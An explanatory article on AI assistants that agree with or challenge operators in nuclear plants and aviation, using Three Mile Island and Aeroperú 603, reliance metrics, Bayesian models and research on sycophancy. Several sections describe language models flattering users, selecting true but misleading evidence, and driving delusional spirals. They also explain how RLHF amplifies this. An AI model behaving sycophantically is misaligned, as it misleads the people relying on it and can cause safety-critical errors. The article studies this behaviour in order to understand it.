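# AI assistants that challenge or echo operators in safety-critical work

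## Operators, assistants and the four outcomes of advice

Operators are the people who run nuclear plants, refineries, aircraft and sectors of airspace using instruments. In normal conditions, much of their work is monitoring. When something goes wrong, they have to diagnose it, using their gauges to infer the state of a system that nobody can see directly. The gauges may be faulty or may measure something slightly different from what the operator needs to know, and the state keeps changing in the meantime. Waiting for better data carries risk, acting on a wrong diagnosis may carry more, and some of the available actions are hard to reverse.

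Engineers have given operators automated advice for decades through alarms, conflict alerts and diagnostic displays. Newer assistants built on large language models, the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, reply in prose to what a person writes and can comment on the operator's own judgement. They can agree with it or pose an *epistemic challenge* by offering contrary evidence, an alternative explanation or a pointed question. Whether agreement or challenge helps depends largely on whether the operator's first judgement was right, which the operator does not know at the time.

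### Three Mile Island

The accident at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979 is a useful case, although it involved no AI. A competent crew held a wrong diagnosis for more than two hours, and the correction seems to have come from someone who had not been in the room.

At Three Mile Island, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators tripped 37 seconds after 4:00 a.m., and the turbine tripped with them, according to the timed summary in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Investigation into Information Flow during the Accident at TMI* (1981). Within three to six seconds, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose to 2,255 pounds per square inch, at which a relief valve opens to let steam out. At eight seconds the reactor shut down automatically. Pressure then fell, and the relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the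 control panel went out, and the crew took this to mean that the valve had shut, when it meant only that the electrical power holding the valve open had gone off.

The operators also wrongly believed that the cooling system held too much water. They had no gauge for the water level over the reactor core, so they relied on the level in the pressurizer, a tank that regulates the system's pressure. That level was rising, and they had been trained to read a high level as a sign of too much water and to avoid filling the tank completely. When emergency pumps automatically started injecting water at high pressure, the operators cut the flow back within minutes. But the system was losing coolant through the open valve. According to the account of the first day in *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, it lost some 32,000 gallons in the first 100 minutes, over a third of its capacity. Closing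 a backup valve, known as the block valve, would have stopped the leak. By the same account, either closing that valve or leaving the injection pumps on would have limited the accident to a minor inconvenience for the utility.

The crew had evidence against its diagnosis. Pressure stayed low while the pressurizer level climbed, which would be unusual if the system had too much water in it. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, but the operators attributed this to a small leak they had known about before the accident. Later the main coolant pumps began to vibrate because they were moving a mixture of steam and water, and the crew switched them off. Human-factors researchers call this a *fixation error*, a failure to revise a diagnosis despite available evidence against it.

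The label can be unfair to the people it describes. Each of those signs had an innocent explanation, and the instrument that mattered most to the crew was misleading. Another crew had already misread it. The President's Commission, which John Kemeny chaired and which investigated the accident, described an incident in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The relief valve stuck open, pressure fell, the pressurizer level rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the high-pressure injection. The incident had no serious consequences, because the reactor was running at only 9 percent power and the operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The Commission counted it among several warnings that the manufacturer and the NRC had disregarded. Since two crews at two plants made the same mistake from the same gauge, the cause probably lies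 more in the gauge and the training than in the operators' temperament. A third crew, or an assistant that had learned from the same procedures, could be expected to make the same mistake.

At Three Mile Island the relief valve stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. Edward Frederick, one of the operators on duty, testified that the crew closed the block valve at the suggestion of a shift supervisor who had just come in for the next shift. But Leland Rogers, the manufacturer's representative at the site, had asked on a conference call at about that time whether the block valve was shut, and his question may have prompted the action instead. Either way, the prompt came from someone who had not spent the previous two hours explaining the readings away, though the supervisor proposed an action and Rogers only asked a question.

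A challenge can correct an action without correcting much of the diagnosis behind it. The newcomer got the valve closed, which stopped the leak, but the crew still did not know how much water they had already lost. They went on holding back the emergency injection for some time afterwards, while the core overheated.

### The four cells

Suppose the crew had had an assistant that morning, and an operator had typed that he thought the relief valve was shut. His first judgement could be right or wrong, and the assistant could agree or disagree with it, which gives four possible outcomes.

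| | Assistant agrees | Assistant disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator first right** | Sound confirmation | Misleading challenge |
| **Operator first wrong** | Belief amplification | Useful challenge |

*Sound confirmation* is the most common outcome wherever operators are good at their jobs. For example, an operator correctly believes that a valve is shut, the assistant agrees, and the operator moves on to the next problem with justified confidence. The main benefit is that the operator saves time and attention.

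In *belief amplification*, the valve is open, the operator believes it is shut, and the assistant agrees. The operator becomes more confident without gaining any independent evidence. An assistant whose only input was the panel light would produce this result even when working correctly, because it would rely on the same misleading signal as the crew. A language model can also produce this result through *sycophancy*, a tendency to side with the user's stated view whether or not it is correct, and the operator would see no difference between the two cases.

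The newly arrived supervisor supplied a *useful challenge*, because the crew was wrong, the supervisor disagreed, and the crew acted on the objection. Challenging a mistaken operator helps only if the operator acts on the challenge. An operator who dismisses it is left with the original error and may also be irritated with the assistant.

*Misleading challenge*, in which the assistant objects to a correct decision, is a risk of having an assistant that objects at all. For example, a crew might correctly let the injection pumps run while the assistant points to the rising pressurizer level and urges them to throttle back. If they comply, the assistant has caused an error. If they resist, the argument has still taken up time, which was short that morning.

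When making a decision, the operator can see whether the assistant agrees (the table's columns) but not whether their own judgement is right (the rows). That emerges later, in an inquiry or when researchers score an experiment. A designer therefore cannot simply instruct an assistant to challenge operators who are wrong and support those who are right. Anything that makes the assistant object more often will tend to increase its objections to both groups (both cells of the right-hand column), unless it also makes the assistant better at telling them apart.

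Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Closing the block valve on a relief valve that was already shut would have done very little harm, so even a weak suspicion that the relief valve was open justified raising the question. Throttling the injection on a weak suspicion was dangerous. Two challenges that are equally likely to be right can therefore deserve quite different treatment, depending on what the operator would do if persuaded.

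The grid is simplest for a yes-or-no question, such as whether a valve is open. When there are several possible diagnoses, an assistant can disagree with a wrong operator and still be wrong itself. If it had blamed a leaking steam generator tube, for example, it would have replaced the crew's false belief with another. Whether that counts as useful depends on whether it led anyone to recheck the instruments. Prose answers can also be harder to classify because, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a language model's output can be partly correct. An answer that gives the right symptom but the wrong remedy has to be split up before anyone can place it in the grid.

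### Measuring reliance

Much of the older research asked people how much they trusted a system, but trust is an attitude and does not reliably predict what people do. Ibrahim and colleagues define overreliance as a behaviour, and note that people also rely on a system to save time or reduce workload, whatever they think of it. An operator with little trust in an assistant may still accept its answer at the end of a night shift. The measures below therefore count actions, except for one that measures confidence.

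The usual experiment has a person act as judge and an AI system as adviser. The participant records a first answer and a confidence rating, sees the advice, and then gives a final answer and a second rating. From those records a researcher can compute:

- **Overreliance rate** = cases in which the person ends on the assistant's wrong answer ÷ all cases in which the assistant is wrong.
- **Underreliance rate** = cases in which the person ends by rejecting the assistant's right answer ÷ all cases in which the assistant is right.
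- **Switch rate after disagreement** = cases in which the person moves to the assistant's answer ÷ all cases in which the first answer and the advice differ.
- **Change in confidence after agreement** = the average of (final rating − first rating) over all cases in which the first answer and the advice coincide.

The last two need to be split by row, according to whether the person was initially right or wrong. A switch is a gain if the person was initially wrong and a loss if they were right. A rise in confidence is harmless, and often welcome, if the person was right, but it is belief amplification if they were wrong.

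An invented example shows why the split matters. An operator answers 100 yes-or-no questions and initially gets 70 right. Of two assistants, one mostly echoes the operator's answers and the other challenges them far more often. The operator never changes an answer when an assistant agrees with it, and each agreement raises the operator's confidence by 10 points on a 100-point scale.

| | Echoing assistant | Challenging assistant |
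|---|---|---|
| Sound confirmation | 65 | 50 |
| Belief amplification | 25 | 10 |
| Useful challenge | 5 (operator switches in 4) | 20 (switches in 12) |
| Misleading challenge | 5 (switches in 1) | 20 (switches in 9) |
| Assistant's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Operator's final accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| Overreliance rate | 26/30 = 87% | 19/30 = 63% |
| Underreliance rate | 1/70 = 1% | 8/70 = 11% |
| Switch rate after disagreement | 5/10 = 50% | 21/40 = 53% |
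| Change in confidence after agreement | +10 | +10 |

Each assistant is right 70 times and leaves the operator with 73 right answers and 27 wrong ones, but the wrong answers are of different kinds. With the echoing assistant, 25 of the 27 are answers the operator had reached unaided and now holds more firmly, with no recorded disagreement to prompt a second look. With the challenging assistant, only 10 are of that kind. In another 8, the operator rejected a correct objection, and in the remaining 9, the operator had been right until the assistant intervened. A control room would need different safeguards against each kind of error.

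Which assistant has the higher overreliance rate depends on how the rate is defined. The definition above counts every case in which the person ends on a wrong answer that the assistant shared, even if the person held that answer from the start, and by this count the echoing assistant looks worse. A narrower version takes only the cases in which the person was right at first and the assistant was wrong, and measures how often the person gave way. That rate is 1 in 5 for the echoing assistant and 9 in 20 for the challenging one, so the ranking reverses. Both versions are legitimate. The narrower one counts only errors that the assistant caused, and the wider one also counts errors that it failed to stop. A study that reports only one of them can make either design look safer, depending on which it reports.

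Averages hide even more with real operators, because professionals are usually right. Suppose a crew makes the correct call in 980 of 1,000 cases and has an assistant that always agrees with it. The assistant is 98 percent accurate but contributes nothing. Its underreliance rate is zero and its overreliance rate is 100 percent, but the overreliance rate is based on just 20 cases, which an evaluation of ordinary operations could easily miss or average away.

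*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same criticism of the research literature. No single measure, whether accuracy, agreement with the AI or switching, shows whether people can tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. A person who follows every recommendation from a highly accurate system will score well without making that distinction. The review started from 729 search results and kept the 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance, overreliance or underreliance with objective metrics. Twenty used a sequential procedure like the one just described, and four showed the task and the advice together, with some studies using both. The second procedure is closer to how many tools work in practice, but it records no first answer, so researchers can see that a person ended on wrong advice but not which row the case came from.

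The more serious limitation for control rooms is that the participants were novices in 20 of the 22 studies. Only two studies tested people with knowledge of the domain or of AI. The settings Raees and Papangelis list include education, business and leisure. In seven of the studies the researchers simulated the AI system, which lets experimenters decide exactly when it errs and so collect enough cases of each outcome. Such studies can establish how people in general respond to agreement and objection, but separate research is needed to find out how far this applies to a licensed reactor operator, who has years of practice and answers for the result.

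Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models classify 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and counted an entry as overreliance only when all three agreed. The number of these incidents rose between 2015 and 2025 as AI spread, and they made up a sustained share of the total. But nobody can calculate a reliance rate from the database, because it covers only cases where something went wrong. It doesn't count how often people followed wrong advice without consequences, or followed right advice.

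### Where assistants stand in late 2026

US nuclear plants have quickly adopted language-model assistants, mainly for paperwork. Nearly all of the country's 94 reactors have been offered AI tools this year and most have accepted, according to an October report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The report describes tools from two suppliers, Nuclearn and Atomic Canyon, that search large collections of documents, help staff prepare regulatory filings, and find out how a plant solved a similar problem before. Their output goes to people, and the magazine states that the tools are not used anywhere near plant operations.

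Atomic Canyon (2026) announced in August that the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) was available to the whole North American nuclear fleet after six months of pilots. The company developed it with three industry bodies, including the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects reports of past events at plants. One part of NIVA answers questions in plain language and cites the source records. Another searches the event reports by meaning as well as by keyword and lets users ask follow-up questions. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) describes NIVA as a way to get through massive amounts of documents to help with decisions and problem-solving.

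The suppliers and their customers have been explicit about this boundary. Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, was an early adopter of Atomic Canyon's software. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reports that Maureen Zawalick, an executive at the plant, called the tool a "copilot" and not a "decision-maker". She estimated that staff spent about 15,000 hours a year searching databases and procedures. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, told The Markup emphatically that he did not want AI running his nuclear plant.

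An assistant with no access to the controls can still influence an operator's judgement. Someone who suspects that a relief valve is leaking slightly will search for leaking relief valves, and a good search tool will return a page of them, each properly cited. These results can strengthen the suspicion even though the tool has offered no opinion. A troubleshooting assistant for NIVA is also in development. It is meant to guide users through technical questions with vetted information, and Atomic Canyon aims to pilot it before the end of 2026. A user with a theory about a fault will then be putting it to a system that can agree or object.

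Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how engineers at Argonne National Laboratory combined a diagnostic program called PRO-AID with generative AI to explain faults to operators in clear language. PRO-AID diagnoses the fault and the language model explains it. This division could make it easier to trace the assistant's agreement or disagreement back to plant data.

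Some officials want AI to do much more than advise operators. 404 Media reported that Rian Bahran, a US official, presented slides at an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium with an estimate of less than five percent human intervention during normal operations. Heidy Khlaaf, head AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that other safety-critical fields typically require meaningful human control. The slides express an ambition and do not describe any operating plant. If that ambition were realised, operators would be needed mainly in abnormal conditions, when diagnosis is hardest, and would have less daily practice to draw on when making their first judgement.

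The familiar advisory systems in aviation and process plants are older than language models. An airliner's collision avoidance system uses signals from nearby aircraft to work out whether the pilot should climb or descend, and a refinery alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a set limit. Both can be wrong, and operators can follow them too readily or ignore them. But unlike a language model, which receives the operator's opinion in the question itself, neither system takes that opinion as an input, so neither can shift its advice to match it.

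## How much an assistant's agreement is worth as evidence

When an operator says that a valve is shut and an assistant agrees, the operator has reason to be surer only if the assistant would have been less likely to agree had the valve been open. If it would have agreed in either case, its reply carries no information about the valve. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, multiplies the operator's initial odds of being right, which are 7 to 3 for someone who is 70 percent sure, by a *likelihood ratio*. This ratio is the chance that the assistant agrees if the operator is right, divided by the chance that it agrees if the operator is wrong.

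### Echoes and second opinions

Suppose a diagnosis has only two possible answers, and the assistant echoes the operator with probability *s* and otherwise judges the evidence independently, getting the right answer with probability *a*. Real assistants don't choose at random whether to echo, but the model separates echoed agreement from independent agreement, which look identical on the screen.

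A correct operator hears agreement whenever the assistant echoes, and also whenever it judges independently and is right. Together these have probability s + (1 − s)a. A mistaken operator hears agreement whenever the assistant echoes, and also whenever it independently makes the same mistake, which comes to s + (1 − s)(1 − a). Dividing one by the other gives:

Likelihood ratio of agreement = [s + (1 − s)a] ÷ [s + (1 − s)(1 − a)]

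If the assistant never echoes the operator, the ratio is a/(1 − a), which is 9 for an assistant that is right nine times in ten. If it always echoes the operator, the ratio is 1 and the odds do not change. The table shows this for an operator who is 70 percent sure and an assistant with a = 0.9. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real system.

| Chance of echo (s) | How often the assistant agrees | Chance the operator is right, after agreement | Chance the operator is right, after disagreement |
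|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66% | 95% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 69% | 92% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 80% | 21% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 72% | 21% |
| 1 | 100% | 70% | (never disagrees) |

Out of 1,000 diagnoses, the operator gets 700 right and 300 wrong. An independent assistant agrees with 630 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, so about 95 percent of the diagnoses it agrees with are right. An assistant that echoes the operator half the time agrees with 665 of the right ones and 165 of the wrong ones, which lowers that share to 80 percent.

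Now suppose the operator has the half-echoing assistant but believes it is independent. After each agreement, the operator is about 95 percent sure, when about 80 percent would be justified. Over the 830 agreements, the operator expects to be wrong about 38 times but is wrong 165 times. Each agreement raises the operator's confidence by 25 points, of which 10 are supported by the evidence and 15 are belief amplification.

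The gap widens when there are more diagnoses to choose from. If there are five possible faults and the assistant's independent errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the operator and assistant will rarely make the same mistake by chance. Independent agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 36 and raises the operator's justified confidence from 70 to almost 99 percent. For the half-echoing assistant, the ratio rises only slightly, to 1.85, which justifies 81 percent confidence. Operators are used to treating agreement on an unusual diagnosis as strong confirmation. They are right to do so with independent colleagues, but an assistant that echoes them agrees just as readily with an unusual diagnosis as with a common one.

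Disagreement behaves differently. An assistant cannot object while it is echoing, so every objection comes from an independent judgement. The likelihood ratio is (1 − a)/a whatever the value of s, and an objection should take the operator from 70 percent down to 21 even if the assistant flatters most of the time. But objections become rarer. The independent assistant challenges 270 of the operator's 300 errors and the half-echoing one challenges 135. (It also raises half as many false objections, 35 instead of 70.)

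This assumes that the assistant echoes the operator at random. If it gives way mainly when its own evidence is weak, its remaining objections are better than average and deserve more weight. The same formula applies in reverse to an assistant designed to object some of the time regardless of the evidence. Its objections lose value, while its agreement keeps full value.

To use any of this, an operator needs some idea of s, which is hard to measure. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) describes the central difficulty as separating sycophantic shifts in a model's belief from rational changes in response to what the user has said. An experienced operator's opinion is evidence, so an assistant that moves towards it may be reasoning well. The distinction matters less for the operator than it might seem, because the operator has already counted that opinion. If the assistant agrees partly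 because of it, the operator should not count it again, even if the assistant was right to consider it.

### A faulty sensor in common

An assistant that isn't sycophantic can still share the operator's mistakes. At Three Mile Island, an assistant that read only the panel light would have concluded, as the operators did, that the relief valve was closed when it was stuck open. A similar error occurred on Aeroperú Flight 603, with an air traffic controller in the assistant's place. The controller confirmed the crew's false altitude reading because the altitude on the radar display came from the aircraft's own faulty system.

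The flight, a Boeing 757, left Lima on the night of 2 October 1996, and its altitude and airspeed readings soon stopped making sense. Maintenance staff had left adhesive tape over the static ports, openings in the fuselage through which the aircraft senses outside air pressure, and nobody noticed it before departure, according to the official findings in Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 757-23A N52AW, Wednesday 2 October 1996*. The crew asked the controller for their altitude, and he read it off his radar display. But the display took that figure from the aircraft's transponder, as Ladkin (1996) pointed out in an analysis compiled during the investigation. The transponder took it from the blocked static system, so the controller was repeating the altitude that the crew's own altimeter showed.

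At one point the controller confirmed that Aeroperu 603 was at 4,000 feet. According to Fear of Landing's *“It must be fictitious!” Aeroperu 603*, the crew then believed they had independent verification of their height and stopped worrying about it. Later a ground-proximity warning sounded. In Ladkin's account, taken from the trade press, the first officer checked with the controller, who replied that the aircraft was indicating 9,000 feet, and the captain started to descend. The aircraft hit the sea, killing all 70 people on board.

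The warning was genuine. *B752, en-route, vicinity Chancay Peru, 1996*, a summary of the investigation, reports that the captain thought such warnings were false because they contradicted the altimeter, which the controller had corroborated several times. The investigators also faulted him for not noticing the radio altimeters, which measure height by a radar-like method and do not use the static ports. So the crew had an independent source of height on board, and the controller's false confirmation seems to have helped them discount it.

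Shared errors lower the likelihood ratio even when the assistant never flatters the operator. Suppose s is zero and half of the operator's errors come from a bad sensor that also misleads the assistant. In all other cases the assistant is right nine times in ten. It then agrees with 90 percent of correct judgements and 55 percent of mistaken ones, a ratio of about 1.6. Its agreement raises the probability that the operator is right from 70 percent to 79 percent, almost the same increase as with the half-echoing assistant. The ratio was 1 for the controller and the altimeter, because he would have read out the altimeter's figure whether it was right or wrong.

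Unlike echoing, a shared sensor weakens the assistant's objections as well as its agreement, because the assistant misses many of the errors it should catch while still raising its usual number of false alarms. In this example, an objection lowers the operator's confidence to 34 percent, compared with 21 percent when the assistant echoes. Hiding the operator's opinion from the assistant until it has given its own prevents echoing, but the two will still agree if they rely on the same faulty gauge, so they need a different instrument.

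### Asking again

The Aeroperú controller confirmed the altitude several times, and each confirmation could feel like new evidence. An operator who asks an assistant three times, and treats each agreement as independent and 90 percent accurate, multiplies the odds by 9 each time, which raises their confidence from 70 percent to above 99.9 percent. If the assistant works from the same data and would give the same answer every time, the second and third replies have a likelihood ratio of 1 and leave the odds unchanged. With a half-echoing assistant, the three replies together still justify only 80 percent confidence.

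Rephrasing the question doesn't help much if it still contains the operator's opinion. A reworded reply with a new explanation doesn't help much either, unless the explanation brings in a reading that the operator had not yet considered. Other people can also add to the apparent agreement. If an operator tells a supervisor what the assistant concluded, and the supervisor puts the same theory to the same assistant, control room staff may record that three parties agree when only one of them made a judgement and the others repeated it.

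Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that depends wholly on another can add evidence. In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that what he calls the non-independence principle, which says that such an opinion adds nothing, is not true in general. For instance, a person who follows an expert may have used good judgement in choosing that expert, and the choice is then some evidence. A half-echoing assistant also depends on the operator and still adds a little. In both cases, the agreement is evidence only if it was more likely when the first opinion was true than when it was false. An assistant that always echoes whoever is on shift would agree either way, so its agreement adds nothing.

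### Evidence chosen to fit a hypothesis

Assistants usually back their agreement with reasons, examples and past cases, and an operator who distrusts a bare "I agree" may be willing to learn from these. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, work out what happens to a rational person when the assistant picks its examples to suit that person's theory.

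Their reasoner starts with some data, d₀, and assigns a probability to each hypothesis. It then draws one, h*, according to those probabilities and tells the assistant which one it drew. An unbiased assistant ignores h* and returns data from the real process. As the data accumulate, the reasoner increasingly favours the hypothesis that best predicts them, and if the true hypothesis is among the candidates, its probability goes to 1.

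A sycophantic assistant instead returns data of the sort that h* would produce. The reasoner doesn't know this and updates as though the data came from the world. Batista and Griffiths average the resulting belief over all the hypotheses the reasoner might have named and all the data the assistant might have returned, and the terms cancel:

average of p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(h | d₀)

Here d₁ is the new data. The average belief after the conversation equals the belief before it, so a population of such reasoners gets no closer to the truth. But each individual keeps receiving data that fit h*, and becomes steadily surer of it. Suppose 100 operators each think it 70 percent likely that a valve is shut, and 70 of them suggest "shut" to the assistant while 30 suggest "open". After enough tailored evidence, about 70 will be nearly certain that it is shut and 30 nearly certain that it is open, but the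 group will know no more about the valve than it did at the start.

None of the evidence has to be false. Batista and Griffiths tested the idea with a version of the 2-4-6 task, which Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason's participants had to discover the hidden rule behind the numbers 2-4-6, and they mostly proposed sequences that fitted the theory they already had. In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers must be even. Participants saw 2-4-6, stated a theory, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. An assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Chat then showed them another sequence. Each participant completed three rounds.

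The researchers recruited 557 people online and varied the assistant's instructions. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming assistant might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming one 2-8-14. Both sequences follow the true rule. Another assistant showed random sequences of even numbers regardless of the guess, and a default version had no instructions about which sequences to choose.

| Assistant | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence, round 1 to round 3 |
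|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| Default | 5.9% | +5.4 points |
| Disconfirming | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Random sequences | 29.5% | −56.8 points |

A fifth assistant, with instructions to validate participants enthusiastically but none about sequences, led 11.8 percent of them to the rule.

Confidence rose among people with the confirming assistant and fell among people with the disconfirming one, even among those who never found the rule (+10.5 against −15.8 points). The default assistant raised confidence about as much as the one instructed to confirm. An operator could therefore get evidence tailored to their beliefs from an assistant that nobody had set up to flatter them.

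The discovery results are weaker evidence on whether challenge helps. Confirming and disconfirming assistants did not differ significantly in how many people found the rule. The default assistant did significantly worse than the disconfirming one only on a one-sided test, and narrowly (p = 0.043). The clear difference was between the default assistant and random sequences, a comparison Batista and Griffiths label exploratory. Perhaps a sequence like 2-8-14, which refutes "increases by 2", is still consistent with "goes up in equal steps", while a random set of even numbers rules out many theories at once. If so, an operator may learn more from a representative sample of readings than from an assistant that looks for an objection to the current theory.

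The random-sequence group's drop in confidence comes from a somewhat selected set of people, because that group had the most missing final ratings, 16.1 percent against 1.8 percent in the confirming group. Participants also had nothing at stake, and earned $1.10 for a task that took a median of 5.4 minutes. A 57-point drop in confidence was reasonable in a game that most of them were losing, but a control room operator whose confidence fell that far might hesitate over a correct and urgent action.

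The nearest equivalent in today's nuclear plants is probably document search, where the results depend on what the engineer already suspects. If an engineer who suspects a leaking relief valve searches for reports of such leaks and finds ten, all ten may be true. But counting them as ten independent signs of a leak would be the mistake the reasoner makes in Batista and Griffiths' proof.

### Spiralling belief in an ideal reasoner

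In that proof, the group's overall belief does not change. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) study how often an individual becomes nearly certain of something false. The researchers, from MIT and the University of Washington, started from almost 300 reported cases in which long chatbot conversations left people convinced of outlandish ideas. Those cases are far removed from plant operation, but the model is general enough to cover an operator's belief about a valve.

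A simulated user starts at 50 percent on a yes-or-no question. In each round, she states an opinion chosen according to her current belief. The bot privately draws two pieces of evidence, each with a 60 percent chance of pointing to the truth, and reports on one. With probability π, it is sycophantic and gives whichever report, true or invented, would most strengthen the opinion she just stated. Otherwise, it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully. She then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, assuming the bot is impartial. The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted how many users ever reached 99 percent confidence in the false answer.

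With an impartial bot, almost no users ended up believing the false view. The rate was significantly higher even at π = 0.1. At π = 1 it reached one half, because the bot's reports contained no information about the world and the outcome depended entirely on the user's initial leaning. A bot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's opinion, did less harm at every level of π. The extra harm comes from feedback. A user who leans slightly toward the false view is more likely to voice it, and the bot then gives her more support for it.

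Restricting the bot to true reports lowered the rate but did not remove the effect. In the model, two items each have a 40 percent chance of pointing the wrong way, so at least one does so 64 percent of the time. A bot that always flatters will report that item to a user who voices the false view, so the user receives true but misleading evidence in 64 percent of rounds, compared with 40 percent from an impartial bot.

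Whether this shows that an *ideal* reasoner spirals depends on whether "ideal" includes being right about the source. The user's arithmetic is perfect, but she is wrong about her source, like the operator who took a half-echoing assistant for an independent one. Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how the bot might flatter and estimates π as she goes. Her rate of false certainty was far lower. It was still significantly above the impartial baseline for π between 0.1 and 0.5, and fell at higher values because constant flattery is easy to detect. If her model of the bot is correct, probability theory implies that she can reach 99 percent confidence in the false answer in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the values of π she thought possible. The steep climb towards one half therefore requires a user who wrongly trusts the bot.

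People may well misjudge how much an assistant's agreement is worth as evidence. In a preprint experiment reported in PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, participants tended to see agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased, and one-sided facts increased their certainty more than validation did. The informed user in the simulations also had more trouble with a bot that selected true facts than with one that made them up, because selection is harder to detect. Plants that choose assistants because they cite real documents should consider that result.

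The level of sycophancy in the model is less well supported. Chandra and colleagues give 50 to 70 percent as an order-of-magnitude estimate for leading language models, based on tests by Fanous and colleagues (2025). Batista and Griffiths report that in those tests, language models behaved sycophantically in 58.2 percent of cases on medical and mathematical questions, but changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7 percent. In the model, π is how often a bot searches its evidence for the most flattering item, and neither figure measures that. The Decoder's *Sycophantic AI chatbots can break even ideal rational thinkers, researchers formally prove* cautions more broadly that the model is highly simplified and leaves open how often such spirals happen with real people.

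Persuading an operator in a control room could take fewer than a hundred rounds, depending on how much weight each reply carries. In the simulation, each report shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.5, so a trusting user needs 12 more misleading reports than sound ones to reach 99 percent confidence. An operator who starts undecided and treats each reply as 90 percent reliable needs only three more misleading replies than sound ones to reach the same confidence.

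Real chatbots also do things that the simulated bot cannot. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs (2026)* found that 36.3 percent of chatbot messages reflectively summarized what the user had said, and 37.5 percent ascribed grand significance to the user. Chatbots sometimes dismissed counter-evidence as well. These logs come from people whose conversations had gone badly wrong, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary use, and a plant assistant is unlikely to ascribe grand significance to an operator's valve diagnosis. It could much more plausibly summarize the operator's own theory, which would add no evidence for it.

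The simulated user's only source is the bot, whereas an operator also has gauges, procedures and colleagues. Independent readings would pull an ideal reasoner back towards the truth, because it would give each one its full weight. Real operators may give them too little weight, as the crew at Three Mile Island did.

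## Why language models side with the user

Any assistant can agree with a mistaken operator if both rely on the same faulty gauge. Language models can also agree because of sycophancy, a tendency to side with the user that comes largely from how developers train them. Developers first train a model to predict text, then adjust it towards answers that people like, usually through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Sycophancy often becomes stronger during this second stage.

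### From ratings to agreement

RLHF starts with people, called raters, who read two answers to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use many such choices to fit a *reward model*, a separate program that gives any answer a score. Under the standard formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two answers' scores equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first. Suppose that 60 percent of the time, raters prefer an answer that goes along with an operator's mistake to one that corrects it. The odds are 1.5 to 1, so the agreeing answer scores 0.41 points higher.

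The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher scores without drifting too far from its original behaviour. In an idealised version of this step,

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score)

where β measures how hard the training pushes for reward. In the example, training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. If the model originally went along with such mistakes 20 percent of the time, it will do so 27 percent of the time at β = 1, 65 percent at β = 5 and 94 percent at β = 10. A mild preference among raters has become a strong habit in the model. Had the raters preferred the correction by the same margin, the rate at β = 5 would have fallen to 3 percent.

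Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the general condition under which training makes a model agree with false statements more often. Under light training, this happens when agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. Under heavy training, it can happen even when corrections score higher on average, if a few flattering answers have extremely high scores. Training has little agreement to amplify if the model almost never agreed with the false statement to begin with.

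To measure how common the problem is, the researchers took factual questions in which the user had stated or implied a wrong view, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with public reward models. Agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. Correcting answers scored higher on the rest, so RLHF should make a model more truthful there. This held up in a second test, in which the researchers drew several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, sycophantic answers became more frequent on the prompts where agreement scored higher and less frequent on the others.

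Raters may prefer agreement because it feels supportive or because they share the user's misconception. Shapira and his co-authors conjecture that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the message also rates the answers. This would be the case at a plant that tuned an assistant on its operators' ratings of replies to their own questions.

Earlier work also linked this tendency to raters' preferences. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues had found a preference for answers that match the user's beliefs in Anthropic's rating data, and that OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. More direct evidence comes from open models whose developers publish a copy after each stage of training. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, measured how much more often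 a model endorses a choice when the user claims to have settled on it. In one such model, OLMo 3.1 32B, training on preference pairs roughly doubled that effect, from 19 points to 42.

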